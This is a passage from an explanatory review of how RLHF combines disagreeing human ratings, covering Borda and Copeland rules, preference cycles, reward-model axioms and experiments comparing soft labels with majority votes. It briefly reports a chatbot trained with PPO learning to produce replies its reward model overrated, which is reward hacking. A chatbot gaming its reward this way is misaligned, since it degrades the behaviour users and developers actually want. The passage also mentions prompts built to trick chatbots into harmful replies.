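A person may also choose differently the second time because both replies were acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each chatbot reply as acceptable or not, instead of making them choose between replies. The replies answered 107 messages about local subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three replies to each message.

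In 70% of these judgements, the person accepted more than one reply. For 79% of the messages, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues use the term hidden consensus for the accepted replies that a single-winner rule would discard. For a message about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three raters accepted a reply with practical advice, and two of them also accepted one about national identity and workplace norms.

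The 79% is weak evidence of shared views, because generous raters would produce almost the same number by chance. The participants accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted each reply about 72% of the time, and about 80% of messages would have had at least two replies that a majority accepted. The finding that individuals often accept several replies is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

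Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can create the agreement that developers think they are measuring. They didn't test this by making other people choose between the same replies. Someone could also find both replies about the sister acceptable and still prefer the warmer one. But when people don't mind which reply they get, a forced choice records a preference they don't have. This seems especially likely when two good replies differ only slightly in tone. A "both are fine" button would prevent some of these false preferences, but HUMAINE's ties on trust suggest that it should be separate from an "I can't judge" button.

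### When scores and choices conflict

Most reward models are trained on people's choices between replies, and those choices can stay the same even when the scores change. Someone who gives two replies 80 and 60 on one day, and 65 and 45 on another, has lowered both scores by 15 points but still rates the first reply higher.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, some crowdworkers scored replies one at a time from 1 to 7, while others chose between the same replies in pairs. Each format's result combined three people's judgements. Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave different results 59% of the time. Often one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and only 14% of all pairs were reversals. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, about a third reversed. The formats matched on 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given how often each produced ties and winners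 (a kappa of about 0.11).

The scores and choices conflicted about a third of the time, but some of that is ordinary disagreement between people rather than people contradicting themselves, because one group of 13 workers gave the scores and a different group of 13 made the choices. One worker's choices matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time.

The format probably matters too, partly because a competing reply changes what people notice. When the researchers collected scores for two replies side by side, these conflicted with the scores from replies rated alone in 58% of 500 pairs. A rater who sees reply A alone may think it sounds perfectly kind, and only notice that it skips the condolences when reply B is next to it. (The opposite results for curiosity in PRISM are a separate matter, since both came from the same slider scores.)

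The format can also change which training method looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on choices and another on scores, using feedback from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 candidate replies. When people chose between these replies and those of an older OpenAI model, the model trained on choices won 45% of the time and the one trained on scores won 39%. When people scored the replies instead, the model trained on choices no longer had an advantage. A developer who evaluates only with choices could therefore overestimate how much training on choices has helped.

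### Objections and the cost of checking

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better model of rater error, which some statisticians would consider sufficient, can't handle all of this because the causes need different treatment. Developers should discard a non-attitude, reword a confusing question, and keep a wavering preference but interpret it with caution. A single estimate of each person's reliability doesn't distinguish these cases. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency, so collecting more ratings won't average them out. The first argument is convincing, but the second depends on the inconsistency measure, which may not separate leniency from instability.

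They also argue that careless raters don't explain most of the inconsistency, because it persists among people who passed attention checks. But they give no figures for those people, and one of their own examples is a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or whether the problems make trained chatbots worse.

Checking whether people give the same rating twice would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each person's ratings should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, 5% repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But they say a reliable estimate for one person takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At 5%, a person would have to rate at least 300 items to reach 15. Contractors who rate replies for weeks can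 do that, but PRISM's participants scored fewer than 50 replies each on average, so 15 repeats would have added about a third to their work.

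## What a single reward does with conflicting preferences

Raters who are perfectly consistent and understand the question the same way can still want different replies. A pooled reward gives each reply only one score, so training has to settle the conflict. Bradley-Terry training does this with a voting rule called the Borda count, although developers rarely choose that rule on purpose.

### Why the scores follow the average win rate

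Borda's rule ranks replies by their Borda scores, which are their average win rates against the other candidates. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that reward models produce the same ranking under idealised conditions. The training pairs must come at random from a fixed set of candidate replies to one message, the number of judgements must be unlimited, and the reward model must be able to give any reply any score without affecting the others. The result holds however much the raters disagree, and even if they don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

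The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out in full, takes three steps:

1. For one pair, let p be the share of raters who prefer reply A, and q the share that the current scores predict. Training minimises the loss −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). When A's score rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate q − p, so training raises A's score if the prediction is too low and lowers it if the prediction is too high.
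2. A's score affects every pair that includes A. At the best fit, no small change to that score reduces the total loss, so the errors across A's pairs must cancel out. A's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. Against the same opponents, a higher score always gives a higher average predicted win rate. The reply with the higher Borda score must therefore have the higher score.

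(In step 3, every reply has to face the same opponents, so the average includes a comparison of the reply with itself, which counts as a tie.)

Only the averages have to be right. The predictions for individual pairs can be badly wrong as long as the errors cancel.

### A compromise that beats the majority's favourite

Suppose the chatbot has three candidate replies to the message about the estranged sister: Reasoned, which gives reasons for sending a letter; Warm, which offers only sympathy; and Mixed, which does some of each. Sixty percent of the raters rank Reasoned first, Mixed second and Warm third. The other 40% rank Mixed first, Warm second and Reasoned third.

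Reasoned wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average win rate is 60%. Mixed wins 40% against Reasoned and 100% against Warm, for an average of 70%. Warm wins 40% against Reasoned and 0% against Mixed, for an average of 20%. Mixed therefore gets the top reward, although 60% of raters like Reasoned best.

Solving the equations from step 2 gives scores of about 1.55 for Mixed, 1.24 for Reasoned and 0 for Warm. The table compares what these scores predict with what the raters prefer.

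| Pair | Raters who prefer the first reply | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned or Mixed | 60% | 42% |
| Reasoned or Warm | 60% | 78% |
| Mixed or Warm | 100% | 82% |

The reward model scores Mixed above Reasoned, although most raters prefer Reasoned, and this is the pair that matters most. Every rater prefers Mixed to Warm, which raises Mixed's score, and the model uses that same score to compare Mixed with Reasoned.

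The gap between Mixed and Reasoned is only 0.31 points, but the next stage of training can turn it into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the starting chatbot writes all three replies equally often. If β, the weight on the drift penalty, is 1, the optimal chatbot writes Mixed 51% of the time, Reasoned 38% and Warm 11%. If β is 0.1, it writes Mixed 95% of the time, Reasoned 5% and Warm almost never, so the 60% who wanted Reasoned would rarely see it.

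If Warm is removed, Reasoned beats Mixed 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. At the same β of 0.1, the chatbot now writes Reasoned 98% of the time, even though no rater has changed their mind and nobody liked Warm best. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, this is a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

It also reconciles two claims about Bradley-Terry training that seem to conflict. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that for a single pair, the best-fitting scores always favour the majority's choice. Borda's rule applies when one set of scores has to fit several pairs at once.

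### How the candidates affect the result

A chatbot produces some kinds of reply more often than others. In the example, Mixed gets the top reward only if Warm makes up more than a fifth of the sampled replies, and below that Reasoned gets it. Which reply gets the top reward can therefore depend on which chatbot supplied the candidates, even if the raters and their preferences stay the same.

Near-duplicates, which social choice theorists call clones, make this worse. Suppose a developer samples five versions of Reasoned, four of Mixed and one of Warm, and raters don't care which version of a reply they get. Reasoned ranks first. If the developer adds two more paraphrases of Warm, so that it makes up 3 of the 12 replies, Mixed ranks first instead. The extra copies help Mixed because it beats them easily. Halpern and colleagues expect such cases to be common, since language models tend to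 express a few answers in many different wordings.

Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives a reply less weight when many others are similar to it. Adding a near-copy of a reply then hardly changes the other scores, as long as raters' preferences differ only slightly between similar replies. But someone has to decide what counts as similar. If the measure mostly reflects subject matter, a kind and a curt version of the same advice will count as near-copies, even though the difference in tone may be exactly what raters care about.

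### What changes after a majority vote

Halpern and colleagues note that training follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's if developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, and each pair has enough raters. Copeland's rule ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. Reasoned wins two, Mixed one and Warm none, so the majority's favourite ranks first. But the results of the votes don't show that 40% of raters put Reasoned last.

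With small panels, the result falls between the two rules. If three raters drawn at random vote on each pair, Reasoned beats Mixed in 65% of panel votes instead of 60%. Reasoned's average win rate is 0.65, against 0.68 for Mixed, so Mixed, the compromise, still wins. With five raters per pair, Reasoned beats Mixed in 68% of panel votes, and its average win rate of 0.68 just exceeds Mixed's 0.66. A developer who increased the panel from three to five to reduce noise would also change which reply the chatbot learns to give.

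An and colleagues propose a training loss that is meant to follow Copeland's rule without a separate vote. The loss flattens out, so very high confidence about a pair does little to reduce it further. They prove that it finds the majority's choice for one pair, but Bradley-Terry training does too. Across many pairs, a loss that is nearly flat on either side of zero favours the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements, which is Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's. Kemeny's rule also puts Reasoned first here.

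### When majorities form a circle

Majority preferences don't always produce a ranking. Suppose there are three equally large groups of raters:

- One ranks Reasoned over Mixed over Warm.
- One ranks Mixed over Warm over Reasoned.
- One ranks Warm over Reasoned over Mixed, perhaps because its members find Mixed half-hearted.

Two-thirds of the raters prefer Reasoned to Mixed, two-thirds prefer Mixed to Warm, and two-thirds prefer Warm to Reasoned. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

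Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same majorities to show why no set of scores can fit it. The scores predict a two-thirds majority only if the winner's score is higher than the loser's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would therefore have to add up to about 2.08. But with any fixed scores they add up to 0, because the cycle ends at the reply where it began.

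The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. The scores would be the same if the raters had no preferences. Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't help, because each reply wins one comparison and loses one.

### Reward models that must generalise

So far, each reply has had a score of its own. A real reward model has to score replies that were not in its training data, so it converts each reply into an embedding and calculates the score from that. Two replies with the same embedding get the same score.

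Dong and colleagues divide the resulting prediction error into two parts. Embedding loss comes from differences between replies that the embedding doesn't capture. Agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding does capture but no single set of scores can fit. If the embedding can't distinguish Warm from Reasoned in the three-group example, the reward model has to predict a 50–50 split between them, though the true split is two to one. A finer embedding removes that error but captures the preference cycle, which no single set of scores can fit.

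The researchers tested this on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. As the embeddings grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so they conclude that a richer representation can be worse.

This conclusion is doubtful. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a reward model built on the finer embedding can reproduce the coarser model's scores, so its best fit can't be worse. Any increase in the total probably came from imperfect fitting, for example because there were too few judgements for each distinguishable reply. A rising agreement cost also doesn't prove that the data contain cycles. The 60–40 example has no cycle, but the scores still fit its three pairs badly.

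The need to generalise can also make a reward model contradict preferences that every rater shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which calculate a score as a weighted sum of a reply's features. They test them against two requirements:

- Pareto optimality means that if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
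- Pairwise majority consistency means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, then it does.

A reward model that can give each reply any score satisfies Pareto optimality, but the success of Mixed shows that it does not satisfy majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that linear reward models can fail both conditions, whether they use the Bradley-Terry loss or another loss with the usual convex shape.

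Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the Pareto failure with an example that has one rater. Suppose the rater values a reply at 0.1 times its detail plus its warmth. Reply A has a detail of 1 and no warmth, B has 0 for both, and C has −0.01 for detail and 0.01 for warmth, so the rater ranks A over C over B. Suppose also that the reward model can move weight between detail and warmth but can't increase the overall size of its weights. Putting weight on detail makes its predicted probability that the rater prefers A much higher in the two pairs that include A. B and C are so alike that ranking them the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the loss. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks B above C, even though the only rater prefers C.

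Real reward models don't necessarily have a fixed limit on their weights, but disagreement can have a similar effect. When raters split over a pair of replies, a large gap between the two scores raises the training loss whichever reply scores higher, so training keeps the weights small. Large, disputed differences can then determine the weights, and the model may rank two replies in the wrong order when they differ only slightly, even if every rater agrees which is better.

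Taking a majority vote first restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method using only majority results can guarantee Pareto optimality. They offer a method that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, considering at each position only the replies a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choosing the one with the most majority wins. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim the method trains better chatbots. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry training does, including on real preference data.

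Hollender and Kraiczy extend the Pareto failure to two more flexible kinds of model, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. In their construction, though, the examples grow more elaborate as the models become more flexible, from 8 replies for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for one of degree 10. They also show that linear models regain Pareto optimality if the compared replies differ equally in every direction and by the same amount, but real chatbot replies don't differ this way.

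Hollender and Kraiczy think these failures matter more when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a large pool of raters, who will rarely be unanimous about anything. A reply could be better by every principle and still get a lower reward.

### What choices hide about how much people care

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much users can lose because their choices don't show how strongly they prefer one reply to another. It assumes that each person assigns every reply a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two replies with probabilities given by a Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference in that person's values by s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the reply they value more. At s = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time.

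Suppose 20% of users value a compassionate reply at 1 and a plain one at 0, while the other 80% value the plain reply at 0.1 and the compassionate one at 0. With s at 5, choices split almost exactly 50–50, because the minority nearly always picks the compassionate reply and the majority picks the plain one only 62% of the time. But the average value of the compassionate reply is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the plain one, and this difference can't be recovered from the vote totals.

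The researchers define distortion as the best average value that any chatbot could achieve divided by the average value that a training method actually achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

when there are many candidate replies. At s = 5 this is about 2.5. Without a drift penalty, Bradley-Terry training has a worst case somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4, so it might deliver as little as 16% of the achievable value. (Nash learning, a method that doesn't use a single reward, achieves the 2.5.) The same results apply to DPO under these assumptions.

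Limiting drift can make the worst-case distortion much larger, so that it grows exponentially in s. This can happen when most of the comparisons shown to raters include a reply that the starting chatbot almost never writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may misjudge the replies the chatbot can realistically choose between. Developers can reduce this mismatch by collecting comparisons of the chatbot's own replies, but Gölz and colleagues don't know how much that improves the guarantee.

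The choice of pairs matters for public rankings too. Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to its visitors' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked chatbot could be worse for the average user than a lower-ranked one, by a factor with no upper limit.

These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how much value a typical chatbot loses. They also depend on measuring everyone's satisfaction on the same scale from 0 to 1, which not everyone accepts.

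### For and against the compromise

The strongest argument for Borda's rule is that it takes account of people who lose. Mixed is nobody's last choice, while 40% of raters put Reasoned last. If each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, Reasoned averages 0.6. Mixed averages more if the majority values it at more than a third, so it is the better choice unless the majority strongly dislikes it. A majority vote would choose Reasoned even if the majority thought Mixed was nearly as good.

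Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which Borda scores rank replies by average value. Roughly, people's opinions must vary around the average in the same way for every reply. Bradley-Terry training therefore produces a sensible ranking when raters disagree about as much over one reply as over another.

A single reward does worse when only some replies are divisive. In a simulation by the same researchers, some options were worth a lot to half of the people and nothing to the rest. The learned scores for these options followed their Borda scores, which were much lower than their average value would suggest. Halpern and colleagues report a long-standing criticism that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. For chatbots, this would mean favouring replies that few people object to but few love.

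Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students lose a lot. This is a good argument against relying on choices alone. Majority voting would have the same effect, so the example doesn't support it. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help here, though the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

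Some conflicts shouldn't end in a compromise. HH-RLHF combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and the reward model isn't given the standard each rater was applying. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time. A developer needs both kinds of data, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, but few developers would choose a reward model that prefers the harmful reply a quarter of the time.

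Borda's rule also gives people a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of Reasoned's supporters falsely said they preferred Warm to Mixed, the average for Mixed would fall below 0.6 and Reasoned would win. Paid raters have little reason to try this and usually don't know what the other candidates are. The risk is more realistic when the public votes on a chatbot's replies and organised groups care about the outcome.

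### What raters are there to do

The best way to combine judgements also depends on why the developer asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can act as a representative group with the authority to decide how the chatbot behaves.

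| Role of the raters | What disagreement means | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some raters have misjudged what the designers want | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are wrong | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Keep the share on each side |
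| Authority | People legitimately want different things | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a common starting point |

Whether majority voting helps depends on the raters' role. In the earlier panels of five, if each rater has a 60% chance of being right about a fact, the majority is right 68% of the time, so voting improves accuracy. But if 60% of people prefer a reasoned reply, the majority favors it 68% of the time, so voting exaggerates the preference. Keeping the true shares in the training data only partly solves this, because a low β can also exaggerate the majority.

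Coyne recommends matching the raters' role to the question. Their ratings should count as evidence about facts when the question is whether a medicine dose is correct, and as evidence about community standards when it is whether a reply is offensive. Raters should have authority over whether a chatbot takes sides in political controversies. Coyne would leave style, such as an excited or neutral tone, to the designers, because there is no correct answer and the product is theirs.

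That last recommendation is harder to accept for a message like the one about the sister. Whether a reply offers comfort or only advice is partly a matter of style, but it matters more to the user than to the company. Coyne allows that raters may know customers' preferences better than designers do. If so, their judgements are partly evidence of what customers want, and a developer should want to know that 40% of people put the reasoned reply last.

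Problems also arise when different parts of the process assume different roles for raters. Ouyang and colleagues said openly that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and they favoured contractors who agreed with them. That makes sense if the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgement. It would make no sense to present these raters' choices as the views of the public, because the selection would already have removed many of the people who disagreed. Coyne warns that a company could use such a claim to shift responsibility for a chatbot's behaviour onto its raters while keeping most of the control.

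## Training experiments that compare ways of handling disagreement

In theory, training a chatbot on every rating can produce a different result from training it on the majority vote. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training chatbots both ways on the same ratings. Chatbots trained on every rating were less toxic than those trained on majority votes, but this may be because the training used more of the ratings, not because it preserved the disagreement between them.

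### What participants rated

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five chatbot replies and rated each one on a 5-point agreement scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality and 27,375 in total. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, which is close to what Perspective calls compassion.

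All 1,761 pairs of messages and replies dealt with gender. The messages came from existing collections of biased or harmful prompts, and some were openly hostile to women. The replies came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filters. The researchers sometimes prompted it to promote equality, or to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. German participants read translations.

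On average, 3.1 people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups that the researchers compared, so people agreed more than chance would predict but far from completely.

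Of the replies that people rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic and 33.5% stereotypically biased. These combinations aren't necessarily mistakes. When one user asked about a man who had killed a girl, the chatbot matched the user's anger with violent fantasies about punishing the man. A rater could reasonably call that reply both emotionally aware and toxic.

### Which groups rated differently

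The table shows the clear differences between demographic groups. The last column gives the share of the first group that would agree a reply has the quality if half of the comparison group agreed.

| Groups | Quality | Change in odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −17.9% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | −20.9% | 44% |
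| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | +27.9% | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27.1% | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | +58.2% | 61% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | +43.6% | 59% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated replies "18% less toxic", which sounds like a difference in scores. The supplement shows that these percentages are changes in odds, from a regression that merged the five points into agree, neutral and disagree. The differences in what people said are therefore smaller than the percentages suggest. (The paper's abstract also gives 27.9% as the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness, but that is their figure for sensitivity.)

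Of the 70 differences the regressions tested, seven passed the usual threshold, and three or four would be expected to pass by chance. The two results for conservatives are among the weakest, while those for Black participants' sensitivity ratings and men's bias ratings are much stronger. Age mattered most in HUMAINE, but here it affected only helpfulness, and only among people in their fifties. Americans and Germans didn't clearly differ on any of the five qualities.

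### Five ways to use the same ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings, using DPO with the less toxic reply in each pair as the preferred one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score after fine-tuning, and what each method does when three people rate a reply 1, 2 and 5.

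| Method | Ratings of 1, 2 and 5 become | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 1, 2 and 5, as separate ratings | −0.242 |
| Average | 3 (2.67, rounded) | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | One of the three at random, because they tie | −0.158 |
| One random rater | That person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Nothing, because the reply is dropped | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is meaningful and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

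### Whether the disagreement itself helped

The result for averaging is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Averaging hides disagreement, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 give the same label as 1, 3 and 5. If preserving disagreement were the main benefit, averaging should have done much worse than keeping all the ratings, but it came within 0.013, and Ali and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable.

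The amount of data is a simpler explanation for several of the gaps. Keeping all ratings gives 5,475 labels, while averaging, majority voting and picking one rater each give 1,761, one per reply. Picking one rater uses the same kind of rating as keeping them all, but only about a third as many, so the gap between −0.146 and −0.242 could come entirely from the number of ratings.

Full consensus leaves the least data. The supplement notes that this method results in fewer examples but doesn't give the size of any training set. Based on the reported disagreement rates, only about 240 to 270 replies had unanimous toxicity ratings. A DPO example needs two replies to the same message, so there may have been even fewer usable pairs. Because the training set may have been so small, the poor result for consensus is weak evidence that unanimous ratings are less useful for training a chatbot.

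Ties probably explain the gap between averaging and majority voting. The number of ratings can't, because both methods start with the same number of labels. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. Three people clicking at random would all choose different points 48% of the time. The real share was probably lower, but when there are only two raters, any disagreement is a tie. Majority voting was therefore often the same as picking one rater, which would explain why those two methods did almost equally well. Votes between two replies, the kind Copeland's rule uses, tie much less often, so this result may not apply to them.

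Averaging also reduces the noise that comes from some people rating more leniently than others. Each participant rated five randomly chosen replies, so hardly anyone would have rated two replies to the same message. The researchers therefore mostly had to compare ratings from different people to decide which of two replies was less toxic, and a reply could win because its rater was lenient. Averaging three ratings with independent errors makes the typical error about 42% smaller. Keeping all the ratings has a similar effect, because the errors partly cancel out over many training examples.

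A fairer test would give each method the same number of training pairs. Ali and colleagues report matching the amount of data when they compared demographic groups and when they compared DPO with GRPO, but not when they compared ways of handling disagreement. All seven models learned from the same 1,095 people's ratings. Similar results across the models show that the findings don't depend on one model, but a different group of participants might have produced a different ranking of the methods.

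### How far the toxicity results apply

All seven models either had no safety training or had their tendency to refuse removed, so they started out with high toxicity. A commercial chatbot that rarely insults anyone couldn't improve by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences between the methods might also be smaller. The replies in the training data also varied far more than a normal chatbot's would, because some came from a model pretending to believe in patriarchy. It is easier for a model to learn to avoid that persona than to learn which of two polite replies is kinder.

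GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores add more uncertainty. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with them 85% of the time on average, but with so few replies the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The paper doesn't define agreement for a continuous score. A constant bias would affect every method equally, so the large gap between averaging and full consensus is probably real. The gap of 0.013 between averaging and keeping all ratings is too small to interpret.

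A chatbot can also become less toxic by becoming less useful, since a vague reply or a refusal would get a low toxicity score. Participants had rated helpfulness, but the researchers didn't measure it in the trained chatbots. They did test the models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Training on all the ratings changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +2.5 percentage points, which suggests no consistent loss of knowledge. But these questions didn't test whether the models had become evasive when giving personal advice, such as advice about an estranged sister.

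### Later comparisons of hard and soft labels

Other researchers have compared majority votes with soft labels. A soft label is the share of raters who chose an answer, so it is 0.6 if three of five preferred reply A. A majority vote turns the same split into a hard label of 1.

The choice between soft and hard labels affects how confident a reward model becomes. With a soft label of 0.6, the training loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. With a hard label of 1, a wider gap between the scores always lowers the loss on that pair.

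Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models with both kinds of label on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. (In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models stand in for the raters.) Neither kind of label consistently produced more accurate reward models. For the smallest model they used, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while soft labels did better with the other two datasets. The result also depended on model size. With MultiPref, majority labels did better at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and soft labels did better at 8 billion.

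Soft labels produced realistic probabilities more often than majority labels did. Fang and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. On a second test, built from people's preferences, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. For the smallest model, majority labels gave clearly worse scores with three of the four datasets and made little difference with HelpSteer2.

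Overconfidence can matter more once a chatbot trains against the reward model. When Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models only to pick the best of several existing replies, the soft and majority versions performed similarly. When they used the models to train a chatbot with PPO, the chatbot trained with the majority version soon got worse, apparently because it learned to produce replies that the reward model overrated. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a majority vote can harm a chatbot. But the replies were judged by another reward model rather than by people, and the researchers had discarded evenly split pairs, which are the most contested cases.

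Most of the other comparisons train classifiers, which label texts instead of writing replies. Their results are mixed:

- *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared the methods on posts whose raters disagreed about whether they were hateful or merely offensive. Soft labels brought no significant improvement in any group of disputed posts. On posts near the boundary, for example, the scores were 0.605 with soft labels and 0.595 with majority labels.
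- *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, found that learning from soft labels or individual raters changed where the models' predictions matched the raters more than how closely they matched overall.
- *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) found a clear gain. Enthymemes are arguments that leave part of the reasoning unstated, and soft labels raised the share of implicit ones that the model found from 0.608 to 0.706. The training objective changed along with the labels, though, so the gain may not come from the disagreement alone.
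- *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that soft labels matched the raters' uncertainty much better, while hard labels kept a slight lead on a standard accuracy measure.

These experiments are consistent with the claim that soft labels help a model predict how divided people are. A test that counts only the majority's answer as correct won't detect that benefit. The experiments don't support the broader claim that soft labels generally make models more accurate.

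Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, ran a comparison closer to the one missing from Ali and colleagues' study. They used images that many people had labelled, and one of their methods cycled through the individual votes while keeping the training set the same size. Training on individual votes worked better than training on their average as a soft label when each image had only a few votes, and equally well with the full set of votes. This suggests that keeping individual ratings could in itself give a small advantage when there are only three raters per reply. But recognising a picture has little in common with judging a chatbot's tone, so the experiment needs repeating on chatbot ratings.

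Keeping raters separate does not always help either. In the study of hateful posts, a model with a separate component for each rater did worst on the disputed posts, scoring 0.545. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping raters who tend to agree and learning from each group beat both majority voting and a separate model for every rater. A group provides more training examples than one person, and learning from several groups avoids reducing everyone's ratings to a single label.

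### Whether finer rating scales help

Ali and colleagues also tested how much detail a rating scale needs. Training on the 5-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a 3-point scale and 0.198 for a binary one. The 5-point scale therefore reduced toxicity 22% more than the binary scale, a difference of 0.044 on GPT-4o-mini's scale. The evidence that the 5-point scale is better than the 3-point scale is weaker. Ali and colleagues call that difference marginal but report almost the same p-value for it as for the much larger difference between the 5-point and binary scales, so one of the p-values may be a misprint.

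Participants used only the 5-point scale. The researchers made the 3-point version by merging answers, and the binary version by also dropping the neutral ones. Both steps may reduce the amount of usable data as well as the detail. If one reply gets "disagree" and another "strongly disagree", the 5-point scale shows which is less toxic, but on the coarser scales they tie, which gives DPO no preference to train on. Participants might also have answered differently if they had been given only two options, especially those who chose neutral.

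In pairwise comparisons, some developers ask raters whether a reply is slightly or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to use these answers. Developers require a larger score gap for strong preferences, give strong preferences more weight in training, or convert each answer into a probability such as 0.95 or 0.65. In each case, someone has to choose the numbers by hand.

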